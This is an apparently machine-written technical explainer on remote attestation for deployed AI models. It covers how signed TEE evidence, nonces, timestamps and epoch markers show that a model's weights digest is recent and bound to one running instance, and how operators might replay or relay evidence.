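# Verifying that attestations about deployed AI systems are recent and come from one specific instance

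## What an attestation is and what can go wrong with it

Remote attestation lets one computer show another, over a network, what hardware and software it is running. The first computer produces a signed statement about itself, called an attestation, and the recipient uses it to decide whether to continue the interaction. Network operators can use remote attestation to keep machines with vulnerable firmware off their networks, and websites use it to check the security keys people log in with.

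Deployed AI models raise the same question, because the people who use a large model rarely control the machine that runs it. They send prompts to an address and get text back, but they cannot be sure from the text alone which model wrote it or whether anyone ever tested that model. Developers worry about their models being copied. To run a model in somebody else's data centre, they must send the weights (the numbers that training produced) there, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

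A capability attestation is a signed statement of what model is running and what testers found it able or unable to do. For example, a bank might connect to an address that a cloud provider gave it and receive an attestation that the instance answering there runs the weights with digest D, and that those weights passed evaluation E. An instance is one running copy of a model, in one launched environment, on particular hardware. Evaluation E could be a set of tests in which the model failed to write working attacks on computer networks.

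Message B is a weight-access request, sent earlier in the life of the same instance. The weights are stored encrypted on the provider's disks, and a protected virtual machine has just started up with nothing to run. It sends the request to a key broker, the service that holds the decryption keys, and asks for the key to D. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists almost exactly this case among the uses of attestation. In its example, a manufacturer wants to keep customers from seeing the machine-learning model inside the devices they bought, so its server releases the model, or a key to it, only to a protected environment that passes the check. If the broker wrongly believes message B, it cannot take back the key it released, whereas a bank that wrongly believes message A can stop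 using the service once it finds out.

### Hashes, signatures and protected environments

The digest D is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. D therefore identifies one exact set of weights. A copy with a little extra training has a different digest, even if it behaves the same on every prompt the bank sends.

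A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder signed exactly those bytes. The check does not show when the holder signed them or who has passed them on since.

The bank has never seen the public key of a chip in the provider's data centre, so it relies on a certificate chain to verify the key. The chip maker signs a certificate for the chip's key, usually through one or two intermediate keys, and the chain ends at a root key that the bank already holds and trusts.

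The chip's private key would be worth little if the provider's administrators could read or alter the software whose state it signs. On an ordinary server they can, because the operating system has access to every program running on it, and the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, has access to the operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole protected virtual machine, that shuts these lower layers out. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives it two defining properties: isolation, which keeps the lower layers from reading the computation or tampering with it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify signed evidence that connects the computation's output to its code. Phones have long had TEEs. They became an option for large models when graphics processors began to support them, and Nvidia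 made the confidential mode of its H100 generally available in June 2024. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one, so speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid TEEs.

The protection has limits that affect both messages. Makers design today's server TEEs to resist software attacks, but not an attacker who can open the case and attach probes to the memory bus, so the cloud operator has to guard the building. Anyone relying on an attestation also has to trust the chip maker, because the protocol would not stop a maker working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a process running outside a real TEE.

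### From measurement to appraisal

The attester is the machine or protected environment that makes signed statements about itself. Birkholz and colleagues divide it into a part that measures and signs and a part that is measured, and they require that the measured part be unable to tamper with the part that measures it. Otherwise a malicious program could report the measurements of a clean version instead of its own.

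For message A, the process starts at launch. Built-in code that is hard to alter hashes the next piece of software before starting it, that piece hashes the one after it, and so on up to the program that serves the model. Each recorded hash is a measurement. The serving program then hashes the weight files, which yields D. The serving program computes D, rather than the chip, so D is only as reliable as that program. The outsider has reason to rely on the program because the layers below have measured it.

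Next the serving program hands D to the hardware in a field called report data, which the attested software may fill with any value. The hardware adds the measurements and signs everything with the attestation key, the private key that the chip maker vouches for. An identifier of the processor (the chip ID) is included either in the signed data or in the chip maker's certificate. The signed bundle is the evidence, which chip makers tend to call a "quote" or "report". A server for a large model may well produce one bundle from the main processor and one from each graphics processor. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, and have one lead attester collect the others' evidence and pass it on.

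The evidence goes to the verifier, which follows the certificates up to the root, checks whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values, which normally come from whoever built the software. If everything satisfies its policy, the verifier signs an attestation result. The relying party, which is the bank in message A and the key broker in message B, applies its own policy to that result and acts accordingly. Because the verifier handles the evidence, the bank doesn't need to understand every chip maker's evidence format.

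A chip has no record of any evaluation, so an evaluator has to sign a separate statement that the weights with digest D passed E. Only D links this statement to the evidence. The evidence in message B covers only the software that will load the weights, because the virtual machine has no weights to hash yet.

Birkholz and colleagues allow unsigned evidence if it travels over a connection that authenticates the sender and protects the content, though they warn of significant risk. Sardar (2026) rejects unsigned evidence even then in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, an unfinished draft by a researcher at TU Dresden. Without a dedicated signature, the chain of trust back to the chip maker breaks, and the receiver has only the connection's guarantees. Sardar's objection seems right for a remote AI service, because the operator being checked also runs the connection.

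### Two routes to the relying party

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the verifier's result to reach a relying party. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result, as an employer checks an applicant's degree with the university.

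The passport route suits message A. A provider with ten thousand customers can have its machine appraised once and show the same result to all of them, and the verifier need not learn who they are. But the result can become outdated, because the operator may load different weights between the appraisal and when the bank reads the result. The bank therefore has to consider the age of both the evidence and the result.

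A key broker has better reason to take the background-check route. When it receives a request, it has the evidence appraised immediately and then decides whether to grant the request. The verifier and relying party can be the same machine, in which case they need no protocol between them. However, the evidence passes through the relying party and can reveal a good deal about a machine, including a weak firmware version that an attacker might target.

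### Four ways to mislead with a valid signature

The bank can receive message A, verify every signature in it, and still be wrong about the instance at the other end.

- Replay: the operator saves the evidence from Monday, when the machine ran D, swaps in a cheaper model on Tuesday, and presents Monday's evidence as if it were new.
- Relay: a machine that runs some other model forwards the bank's challenge to a genuine attester that does run D, and presents the answer as its own.
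- Diversion: an attacker on the network steers the bank's connection away from the machine it was meant for and towards another one that also passes attestation.
- Forgery: somebody with a stolen or misissued attestation key signs evidence for a machine that has never held D.

Replay involves one attester at two different times, while relay involves two machines at the same time. Sardar distinguishes them the same way. Relay and diversion both connect the bank to the wrong machine. In a relay, that machine presents evidence that another machine made. In a diversion, the machine presents its own evidence, which may be true but describes a machine the bank never meant to reach. Sardar defines diversion more narrowly, requiring that the attacker also has the attestation key of some machine, anywhere in the world. The bank's confidential data leak in this narrower case. For message A, diversion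 without such a key is already harmful, for instance if the bank has a contract with one provider and ends up on another's hardware.

Ordinary network security does not cover all of this, because it usually assumes that both ends of a connection are honest and the danger lies between them. In attestation, one end may be compromised. Sardar's adversary, for example, may have root access or physical access to the machine.

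### What the verifier wants, stated exactly

Authentication theory has a vocabulary for what a check of this kind guarantees. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, arranged the possible guarantees in order of strength. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write them as formulas about two events and apply them to attestation. $\mathrm{Commit}(V,R,n)$ marks the moment at which verifier $V$ completes a check, apparently with attester $R$, on data $n$. $\mathrm{Running}(R,V,n)$ marks the attester's own part, here the signing of the evidence. The weakest guarantee, aliveness, holds if for every $V$, $R$, $n$ and time $i$

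$$\mathrm{Commit}(V,R,n)@i \;\rightarrow\; \exists\, V',n',j:\ \mathrm{Running}(R,V',n')@j$$

If the verifier accepts, then $R$ has at some time produced evidence for someone about something. Stronger guarantees come from fixing the time, the recipient and the subject of the evidence one by one.

| Guarantee | What holds when $V$ accepts evidence apparently from $R$ | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
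| Aliveness | $R$ has taken part in some attestation | The contents may be false or old |
| Weak agreement | $R$ has taken part in one apparently with $V$ | The contents may still be false or old |
| Non-injective agreement | $R$ and $V$ also agree on the data $n$ | $V$ may accept one answer many times |
| Injective agreement | Each acceptance also has its own separate answer from $R$ | $R$ may have answered before $V$ asked |

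Recentness can be added to any of the four. It requires that $R$ acted after $V$ began the check. Injective agreement rules out replay, but it does not ensure recentness. Suppose the verifier numbers its challenges 1, 2, 3 and so on. An attacker can ask the honest machine today for its answer to number 50, tamper with the machine, and hand over the stored answer when the verifier sends number 50. That answer is out of date, even though it has been used only once. Wilson and colleagues call this a preplay attack, and they prove that an injective protocol is safe from it if every check starts with a nonce, an unpredictable value used once.

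Lowe's ordering fits attestation badly in one respect. From weak agreement upwards, the attester must know which verifier it is dealing with. Attestation hardware normally does not, and has no need to. Taken literally, then, a sound attestation protocol fails weak agreement and everything above it, even if replay is impossible. Wilson and colleagues repair this with one-way versions, which drop the verifier's identity and keep the rest. One-way injective agreement reads

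$$\mathrm{Commit}(V,R,n)@i \;\rightarrow\; \exists\, V',j:\ \mathrm{Running}(R,V',n)@j \ \text{ and no other Commit uses } n$$

The verifier loses little by this, since agreement on data that only its own session contains already assures it that the answer belongs to that session. In *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, a set of slides about attestation inside TLS (the protocol that encrypts most web traffic), Sardar (2025) leaves weak agreement out of his own hierarchy and doubts that the formula for weak agreement can ever hold when only the server proves its identity.

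Freshness means that evidence is recent enough for the decision at hand. In Sardar's slides it corresponds to recent one-way injective agreement. For the bank, this means that the attester signed the evidence in response to the bank's challenge and that the bank will not accept the same evidence twice, which rules out replays. Sardar notes that the guarantee fails if the attestation key leaks or the hash function is weak. Forgery therefore defeats the guarantee in every row of the table, because each depends on only $R$ being able to sign as $R$.

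Instance binding is the property that evidence belongs to one particular instance and cannot pass for another's. In the formulas, it depends on what $R$ identifies. In Wilson and colleagues' example, a verifier that monitors medical equipment knows every device's public attestation key, so $R$ identifies a single machine. The bank typically holds only the chip maker's root certificate, so for the bank $R$ means "some genuine chip of this make, running this software". A relay then satisfies even recent injective agreement, because a genuine chip did answer the fresh challenge, though not the one the bank is connected to. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point with laptops, since a company wants only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a given brand.

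One remedy is for the verifier to narrow $R$ by trusting only the keys of particular machines, or an authority that vouches for those machines alone. The other is for the protocol to include in the signed data something specific to this connection. Sardar expresses the second as a separate condition called correlation, which requires that if both ends agree on the evidence, they also agree on the secret of the connection that carried it. He concludes that preventing diversion requires proof of whose infrastructure the machine belongs to, and that preventing relay requires a cryptographic link between the evidence and the connection. Freshness provides neither, and one draft protocol he analyzes delivers fresh evidence but fails the correlation condition.

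## Showing that a message is recent

A signature doesn't show when it was made, so the bank needs another way to tell today's evidence from Monday's. Birkholz and colleagues set out three methods. The attester can include the time in the data it signs, the verifier can send a nonce for the attester to sign, or a separate service can send everyone a new label at regular intervals. Each method limits how old the evidence can be, but none can bring that limit to zero, because the operator may change the machine a moment after it signs. The verifier picks a threshold that suits the decision and rejects anything older. The method also determines how many messages must cross the network, so protocol designers have to choose it early.

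The timing rules compare the times of certain events. Each symbol below is a clock reading at one of these events, and its subscript shows whether the clock belongs to the attester ($a$), the verifier ($v$) or the relying party ($r$).

| Symbol | Event | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| $VG_a$ | Value generated | The serving program finishes hashing the weights and obtains D |
| $NS_v$, $NS_r$ | Nonce sent | The verifier, or the bank, sends a challenge |
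| $EG_a$ | Evidence generated | The chip signs the evidence that contains D |
| $RG_v$ | Result generated | The verifier appraises the evidence and signs its result |
| $RR_a$ | Result relayed | The attester passes the result on to the bank |
| $RA_r$ | Result appraised | The bank checks the result |
| $OP_r$ | Operation performed | The bank sends a prompt |
| $RX_v$ | Result expiry | The verifier's result stops being valid |

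### Timestamps from synchronised clocks

On the passport route, the attester's evidence contains $EG_a$, and the verifier's signed result contains $RG_v$ and $RX_v$. Nobody has to ask for anything first, so timestamps add no round trip. The verifier accepts the evidence if

$$RG_v - EG_a < T_v$$

where $T_v$ is its threshold. The bank tests the result in the same way against its own threshold $T_r$, once when it appraises the result and again before each prompt:

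$$RA_r - RG_v < T_r \qquad\qquad OP_r - RG_v < T_r$$

It can also check the expiry time directly, with $OP_r < RX_v$. Most of these tests compare readings from two clocks, so the parties need a secure way to synchronise them, and each threshold has to allow for the largest clock difference they tolerate.

In many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected environment and under the operator's control. Suppose that on Monday, while the machine runs D, the operator sets this clock to noon on Tuesday. The environment then signs evidence with Tuesday's date. The operator swaps the model overnight and sends the evidence at noon on Tuesday, when it appears to be seconds old. If the verifier checks only that the evidence's age is below a threshold, it will also accept evidence dated next month, because that evidence has a negative age. The verifier should therefore also reject timestamps that are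 further in the future than the tolerated clock difference. This catches evidence sent early, but not evidence that the operator holds back until its false date arrives. To rule that out, the verifier needs grounds to trust the clock itself. Birkholz and colleagues expect these to come from the manufacturer and from claims in the evidence about how the machine keeps its clock synchronised.

Timestamps also don't fully prevent replay. If the threshold is five minutes, an attacker can present the same evidence repeatedly during that time. To prevent this, the verifier has to remember all the evidence it has accepted until the threshold passes. This loses part of the advantage of timestamps, which is that nobody needs to keep a record of each exchange.

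### Nonces

With a nonce, the verifier no longer needs an honest clock in the attester to date the signature. The verifier sends an unpredictable value, the attester's software puts it in the report data, the chip signs, and the verifier checks that the same value came back. The chip cannot have signed the value before the verifier created it, so the evidence is no older than the challenge. The verifier requires

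$$RG_v - NS_v < T_v$$

and takes both readings from its own clock. In return, the exchange needs an extra round trip, and the verifier has to remember every nonce it has sent until an answer arrives or the nonce expires.

The passport route uses two nonces. The verifier's nonce shows that the evidence is recent, and the bank sends a second nonce when the attester presents the result. The verifier signed the result before then, so the result cannot contain the bank's nonce. Instead, the attester can sign the bank's nonce, and the result gives the bank a reason to trust that signature. The background-check route needs only one nonce. The bank gets it from the verifier, relays it to the attester at time $NR_r$ and later forwards the evidence to the verifier. The bank can then check $OP_r - NR_r < T_r$ using its own clock.

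A verifier can combine nonces with timestamps if the attester's clock is tamper-proof but shows the wrong time. One nonce exchange measures the difference between the two clocks, with an uncertainty equal to the duration of the exchange. After that, the attester can send any number of timestamped messages without further challenges. For example, suppose the verifier sends a nonce when its clock reads 100.0 seconds and receives evidence stamped 5,000.0 at 100.8. The attester's clock is then between 4,899.2 and 4,900.0 seconds ahead. If evidence stamped 8,600.0 arrives later, the attester made it between 3,700.0 and 3,700.8 on the verifier's clock, as long as neither clock has drifted.

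### Who creates the nonce, and how long it must be

The attester must not create the nonce. The standard for the Entity Attestation Token, a common format for evidence and results, says that the nonce usually derives from a value outside the attester. Sardar objects to this wording because he thinks it always should. If the attester could choose nonces, the operator could have it pick ten thousand at random on Monday, while the machine runs D, and sign evidence for each. On Tuesday the operator could load another model and give each customer one of the stored pieces of evidence. Every signature would be valid and no verifier would have seen any of the nonces before, but all the evidence would describe the machine as it was on Monday.

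If the relying party and the verifier are separate, either can create the nonce. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), an early version of a draft standard, describes two ways for the relying party to use its own nonce. It can give the nonce to the verifier, which compares it with the one in the evidence. Alternatively, the verifier can copy the nonce from the evidence into its result, and the relying party checks that it matches. The second arrangement also lets a key broker confirm that the result belongs to the request it is handling and not to an earlier one.

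The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) requires a nonce in the Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) to have at least 64 bits of entropy, so an attacker's best guess has at most a 1 in $2^{64}$ chance of being right. A nonce is 8 to 64 bytes long in the binary encoding and 8 to 88 characters long in the text encoding. The upper limit for text is 88 because 64 bytes take up 88 characters in base64, the usual way of writing bytes as text. Eight random bytes carry the required 64 bits, but eight base64 characters carry only 48, so a text nonce of the minimum length cannot meet the entropy requirement. Tschofenig and colleagues set the minimum for text at 11 characters, which is enough.

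Suppose an attacker has recorded a million answers to different 64-bit nonces. The chance that the verifier's next nonce matches one of them is

$$\frac{10^6}{2^{64}} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-14}$$

or about one in 18 trillion. If the attacker requested a thousand new challenges every second, an even chance of one match would take about 400 years. A busy verifier has less margin against repeating itself. With ten thousand customers and one challenge a minute for each, it sends 14.4 million nonces a day, and after about a year it is as likely as not that some two of them are equal. An attacker who has recorded the first answer could then replay it once, at a moment outside the attacker's control. This is a small risk, and a 32-byte nonce removes it for practical purposes.

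All these figures depend on a good random number generator. If the verifier reuses a nonce, the operator can replay the earlier answer. If the verifier derives nonces from something guessable, such as the time of day, the operator can collect answers in advance, which is the preplay attack that Wilson and colleagues describe.

### A new signature on an old fact

A nonce shows that a signature is recent, but the signed facts may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues mention a device that measures itself at boot and stores the values until it can reach the verifier and get a nonce. Tschofenig and colleagues give the example of a bootloader, a program that starts the operating system. Each new nonce requires a new signature, but the bootloader's measurement changes only when someone updates the bootloader.

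The verifier therefore has to add the age of the claim to the time since it sent the nonce:

$$(RG_v - NS_v) + (EG_a - VG_a) < T_{\text{claim}}$$

The first bracket is the time between the challenge and the appraisal, on the verifier's clock. The second is the time between the measurement and the signature, on the attester's clock. Each bracket is the difference between two readings of the same clock, so the two clocks do not need to agree.

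Suppose the bank accepts a digest of the weights only if it is less than 24 hours old. The verifier sends a nonce and finishes its appraisal 0.8 seconds later, but the serving program computed the digest nine days ago, when it loaded the weights. That is nine times the limit. A verifier that checks only the time since it sent the nonce would still accept the digest. The digest's age matters only if someone could have changed the model after it was loaded.

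The second bracket is less reliable than the first, because the attester reports it. The verifier has some reason to believe the serving program, because the evidence covers its code. But if the program reads the time from a clock outside the TEE, an operator can make a nine-day interval appear to be twelve hours by setting that clock back eight and a half days. Also, under the definition of $VG_a$, if an attester does not know how long it has held a value, the value counts as generated when the attester copied it into the claim. A program that reads an old digest from a file could therefore report it as new without violating the definition.

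A safer design has the serving program hash the weights only after a nonce arrives. $VG_a$ then falls after the nonce was sent, so the verifier can use its own clock to put an upper limit on the claim's age. However, hashing adds a delay. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, which takes 70 seconds to hash at an assumed two gigabytes a second. A provider could do that once a day for all its customers, but doing it for every new connection would be impractical.

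### Epoch identifiers

If ten thousand customers each send a nonce every minute, the machine has to sign about 167 times a second. Epoch identifiers avoid this by letting many parties share one challenge. A distributor broadcasts an identifier $I$, and a new epoch begins for each party when it receives $I$. The attester includes $I$ in its evidence. The verifier checks that $I$ is current and copies it into its result. If the distributor has broadcast the next identifier, $I'$, by the time the attester presents the result, the attester sends $I'$ with it. The bank accepts the result if it still counts $I$ as recent.

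The method adds no round trip because no one has to send a challenge, and only the distributor needs a clock. Each receiver stores the last few identifiers, however many machines it deals with. It needs more than one because the broadcast reaches some parties later than others. If the slowest party receives each identifier 30 seconds after the fastest, the receiver has to accept about three older identifiers when an epoch lasts 10 seconds, but only one when an epoch lasts ten minutes.

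The disadvantage is that the evidence can be older. If the verifier accepts evidence from the current and previous ten-minute epochs, that evidence can be up to 20 minutes old. An operator could run D for the first minute of an epoch, obtain the evidence, load a cheaper model, and keep presenting the same evidence, which would stay valid for another 19 minutes.

The method also depends on the delivery of the broadcasts. Birkholz and colleagues describe the following attacks:

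- An attacker who can alter identifiers can hold everyone in one epoch indefinitely, after which nobody can tell old evidence from new. The defence is to protect the integrity of the broadcast and authenticate its sender.
- An attacker who drops identifiers on the way to one party leaves that party in a past epoch. Usually its messages then look stale and others reject them.
- An attacker who delays identifiers can make a verifier accept evidence from a past epoch, although someone has compromised the attester since. A transport that detects missing or reordered messages does not detect delay.

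For the bank, a delay in the broadcast matters most when it affects the verifier's copy. An operator that delays the broadcast to its own machine only makes its evidence look old. To pass off old evidence as recent, the operator has to delay the verifier's copy, and a provider normally does not control that part of the network.

*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for this idea, as of May 2026. It calls the distributor the Epoch Bell. A marker can be a time, a random label, a list of labels for the attester to use in order, or a counter that only goes up. The counter needs the most care because, if the evidence contains only the number, an operator can have the machine sign number 51 while the bell is still at 50. The evidence should instead include the whole marker with the bell's signature, which nobody can prepare in advance without the bell's key.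 Anyone who steals that key can produce markers that look fresh to every verifier.

Large verification services run on many servers, so the server that receives an answer may have no record of the nonce that another server issued. A kind of marker called an epoclet solves this problem. It contains a timestamp in whole seconds and an authentication code, which the servers compute with a shared secret key. Any server can therefore verify a value that another issued, and no server has to store it. An epoclet is 44 to 64 bytes long because the interfaces for requesting evidence tend to limit the challenge to 64 bytes. Outsiders cannot predict it, but it is not necessarily unique, since two requests in the same second can receive the same value. Servers that store nothing also cannot detect when an answer is used twice, so an epoclet provides recentness without the injective part of the guarantee.

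The draft recommends using a marker and a nonce together when each session needs its own answer. The attester puts both into the evidence, and the verifier checks the nonce, the bell's signature and the age of the marker. The nonce alone would be enough for this verifier, but the marker adds a date that other parties can check later, which is useful if the provider shows the same result to thousands of customers.

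### Nonces for certificate requests

The weight-access request of message B would be simplest as a single message, with the evidence inside. But the virtual machine cannot include a nonce it has not received, so it has to ask for one first. Machines that apply for certificates have the same problem. An applicant for a certificate often has to show that its private key is in protected hardware, and it sends the evidence inside the request. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests*, a later version of the same draft, specify the additional exchange:

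1. The device asks the certificate authority for a nonce and may state a length between 8 and 64 bytes.
2. The authority generates a nonce or gets one from the verifier, and returns it, optionally with the number of seconds for which it is valid.
3. The device creates a key pair, obtains evidence that contains the nonce, and sends the certificate request with the evidence.
4. The authority passes the evidence to the verifier and issues the certificate if the result is good.

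An example in the July version by Tschofenig and colleagues uses a 32-byte nonce valid for 600 seconds. The authority does not read the evidence, so it cannot check which nonce the evidence contains. It has to link the request to the earlier nonce exchange in some other way, for instance by requiring both to use the same encrypted session or transaction number. If it cannot, it must not treat the request as an answer to that nonce.

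Every nonce the authority issues takes up memory until it expires, so an attacker can try to exhaust the memory by requesting nonces and never using them. The October version recommends short lifetimes, a cap on the number of open nonces, and rate limits. A key broker that answers requests from the open internet would need the same precautions.

In the May draft, an empty nonce meant that the authority could not supply one, but in the October draft it means that the authority does not need proof of freshness. Software built to the May draft would therefore treat an empty nonce as a failure when the authority meant that the check could be skipped. According to the May draft, the finished certificate does not contain the nonce, so someone who sees the certificate later cannot repeat the freshness check and has to rely on the authority having done it.

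### Stored results and expiry

Birkholz and colleagues allow parties to store and reuse evidence and results, because producing them can take a lot of resources. The verifier can limit reuse by giving each result an expiry time, and the bank, as the relying party, can apply a stricter limit. If its clock agrees with the verifier's, the bank only has to compare the current time with the expiry time, $RX_v$. If not, the verifier states a lifetime, $RX_v - RG_v$, and the bank has to work out how much of it has passed.

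On the passport route, Birkholz and colleagues give this check for the lifetime:

$$OP_r - NS_r < RX_v - RG_v$$

On its own this is too lenient, because the left side starts from the bank's nonce, however long the attester has already held the result. Suppose the verifier issues a result at 09:00 with a lifetime of one hour, and the bank connects at 09:50 and sends its nonce. By this inequality the bank may go on using the result until 10:50, although it expired at 10:00. Birkholz and colleagues also give a separate test of age, which includes the time the attester held the result:

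$$(OP_r - NS_r) + (RR_a - EG_a) < T_r$$

This catches the expired result if the bank's threshold is no longer than the result's lifetime, and the simplest way to ensure that is to use the lifetime as the threshold. The sum slightly overstates the result's age because the attester made the evidence before the verifier made the result, so the bank may reject a result slightly early. The check depends on the attester reporting the holding time honestly.

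The background-check route avoids this difficulty. The bank records the time $ER_r$ at which it forwards the evidence, and checks that $OP_r - ER_r < RX_v - RG_v$. The verifier produces its result only after the bank forwards the evidence, so the bank never starts counting too late.

A stored result also preserves the policy and reference values that the verifier used. If someone finds a flaw in the measured software at 09:30, the result from 09:00 still shows that software as acceptable. Revocation data can go stale in the same way.

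### Repeated challenges in a long session

A bank may keep a connection open for days, so a check at the start gradually goes out of date. The verifier can repeat the check, but it needs a new nonce each time. Sardar points out that replay is possible within a single connection as well as across several. If the protocol uses one challenge for the whole connection, the operator can answer every later check with the evidence from the first.

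Repeating the challenge renews only the signature unless the machine also repeats the measurement. If the serving program hashed the weights only once, when it loaded them, a challenge every minute returns the same increasingly old digest. Repeated challenges can still reveal that the machine has restarted with different software or stopped responding.

Even if the machine measures again for each challenge, the operator can run a cheaper model between challenges that come on a fixed schedule and restore D just before each one. Random timing makes this risky. If challenges arrive at random moments, on average one every ten minutes, a 30-minute swap escapes notice with probability $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A one-minute swap escapes with probability $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, but the chance that all such swaps escape falls with each additional one. Loading a large model also takes time, which limits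 in practice how short a swap can be.

The bank also has to decide what to do when an answer fails to arrive. If it keeps sending prompts anyway, the operator can avoid detection by not answering. The safe rule is to stop sending them once the last good result is older than the threshold. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that applies such a rule to itself. A timer in protected hardware forces a restart if regular, fresh results about the device's health stop arriving, so malware cannot keep control of the device by blocking the checks.

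## Identifying one running instance

A nonce shows the bank that some genuine chip signed the evidence recently. If the provider runs a thousand copies of the same serving software, any of a thousand virtual machines could have supplied that evidence, and their measurements do not tell them apart. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives the rule by which an AMD processor measures a virtual machine at launch:

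$$LD := \mathrm{Hash}(LD \,\|\, \text{page} \,\|\, \text{page metadata})$$

$LD$ is the launch digest, and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The processor applies the rule to each page of memory that the hypervisor loads. The same pages in the same order give the same digest at every launch, so the verifier can use one reference value for every copy of the image. A measurement therefore identifies a class of instances rather than a single one.

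Adding a serial number to each image would make the digests differ, but the verifier would then need a thousand reference values, and the operator could still start two virtual machines from the same image.

### The layers of an instance

An instance has several layers, and each can change while the others stay the same. A restart produces a new virtual machine with the same weights file, software image, processor and GPUs (graphics processors). The process that answers prompts can also restart within one virtual machine.

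For message A, the weights file matters most, because evaluation E applies only to D. The bank also has to identify the software image, which computes D and selects the model that answers a prompt, and the launched virtual machine, where the bank's connection should end. If its prompts are confidential, the bank needs to know about the GPUs too. The particular processor matters less, because the bank's conclusions about the model would still hold if the provider moved the virtual machine to another sound processor.

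In message B, D only identifies the key the virtual machine is requesting. The broker has to know which software image is running, because that software will handle the key. It also has to know which virtual machine was launched, because it will encrypt the key for that machine alone. The processor and GPUs matter more than in message A, because they will hold the decrypted weights.

For both messages, evidence about a virtual machine may be too coarse. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (*ENCLAVEX*, 2026) point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on cloud servers, can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and act there with full privileges. Their design adds an operating system module that hashes the running AI application and signs the hash. An attestation service then releases secrets only to that application.

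*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs many AI agents inside one virtual machine, partly because a protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds to boot and an AMD server supports only about 500 at once. The system combines the digests of an agent's code, model and adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a model) into one identity for that agent. The bank needs this level of detail if one virtual machine serves both D and a cheaper model, because evidence that the machine loaded D does not show which model answered.

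### What the chip makers sign

Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia's GPUs produce their own evidence. The table lists the fields that identify each layer and, for Intel and AMD, the field sizes where the format fixes them.

| Layer | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA | Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | No dedicated field; software can include D in the report data (64 bytes) | No dedicated field; software can include D in REPORT_DATA (64 bytes) | No dedicated field; software can include D in the challenge | None |
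| Software image | MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR3 (48 bytes each) | MEASUREMENT (48 bytes) | Initial measurement | Measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver |
| Launched virtual machine | No hardware identifier | REPORT_ID (32 bytes) | No hardware identifier | None |
| Processor | PPID, in the maker's certificate | CHIP_ID (64 bytes) | cca-platform-instance-id, in the platform token | None |
| Attached GPUs | None | None | None | Certificate for the GPU's device identity key |
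| Process | Only if software records it in an RTMR | VMPL (4 bytes), which gives a privilege level and not a process | Only if software records it | None |

The AMD sizes come from AMD's published firmware specification. Code that Oasis, a blockchain project, uses to read TDX reports has the same sizes for the runtime registers and the report data. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) lists where each maker puts its chip ID.

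Of these makers, only AMD has hardware that creates an identifier for each launch. REPORT_ID stays the same for the lifetime of a virtual machine, so a verifier can recognise the machine when it sees new evidence. On TDX, the software has to supply an identifier. Phala's *attestation fields* describes a system called dstack that adds an instance identifier to RTMR3, a register that software can extend while the machine runs:

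$$\mathrm{RTMR3}_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{SHA384}(\mathrm{RTMR3}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(\text{event}))$$

The verifier recalculates the value from a list of events and checks that it matches the signed one. The identifier is unique only if the software makes it unique.

Some other fields look like instance identifiers but are not. The operator's hypervisor sets AMD's 32-byte HOST_DATA field at launch, so the operator could use it to number its virtual machines but could also give two of them the same number. Intel's certificates also contain a six-byte value, the FMSPC, that identifies a type of platform. A verifier that mistook it for a chip ID would accept any machine of the same type.

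### Giving an instance its own key

An identifier such as REPORT_ID lets the bank compare two pieces of evidence, but the instance cannot sign anything with it. For that, the serving program generates a key pair in protected memory at launch. When a nonce $N$ arrives, the program computes

$$r = \mathrm{SHA512}(\ell \,\|\, N \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(pk) \,\|\, D)$$

where $pk$ is the public key and $\ell$ is a label that states the purpose of the message. It places $r$ in the report data, and the hardware signs it. The program sends $pk$ and D along with the evidence, and the verifier computes $r$ again and compares.

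The outer hash is needed because the field holds only 64 bytes, while a 32-byte nonce, a 32-byte hash of the key and a 32-byte weights digest total 96. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. Intel's library for checking TDX evidence uses a similar construction. It applies SHA-256 to a nonce, the evidence and the outcome of the check, then pads the 32-byte result with 32 zero bytes. Each input needs a fixed or stated length. Otherwise, a label "ab" before a nonce that starts with "c" would give the same string as a label "a" before a nonce that starts with "bc".

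After this exchange, the bank can recognise the instance by asking it to sign a challenge with its private key. (Tying the key to the encrypted connection is a separate step.)

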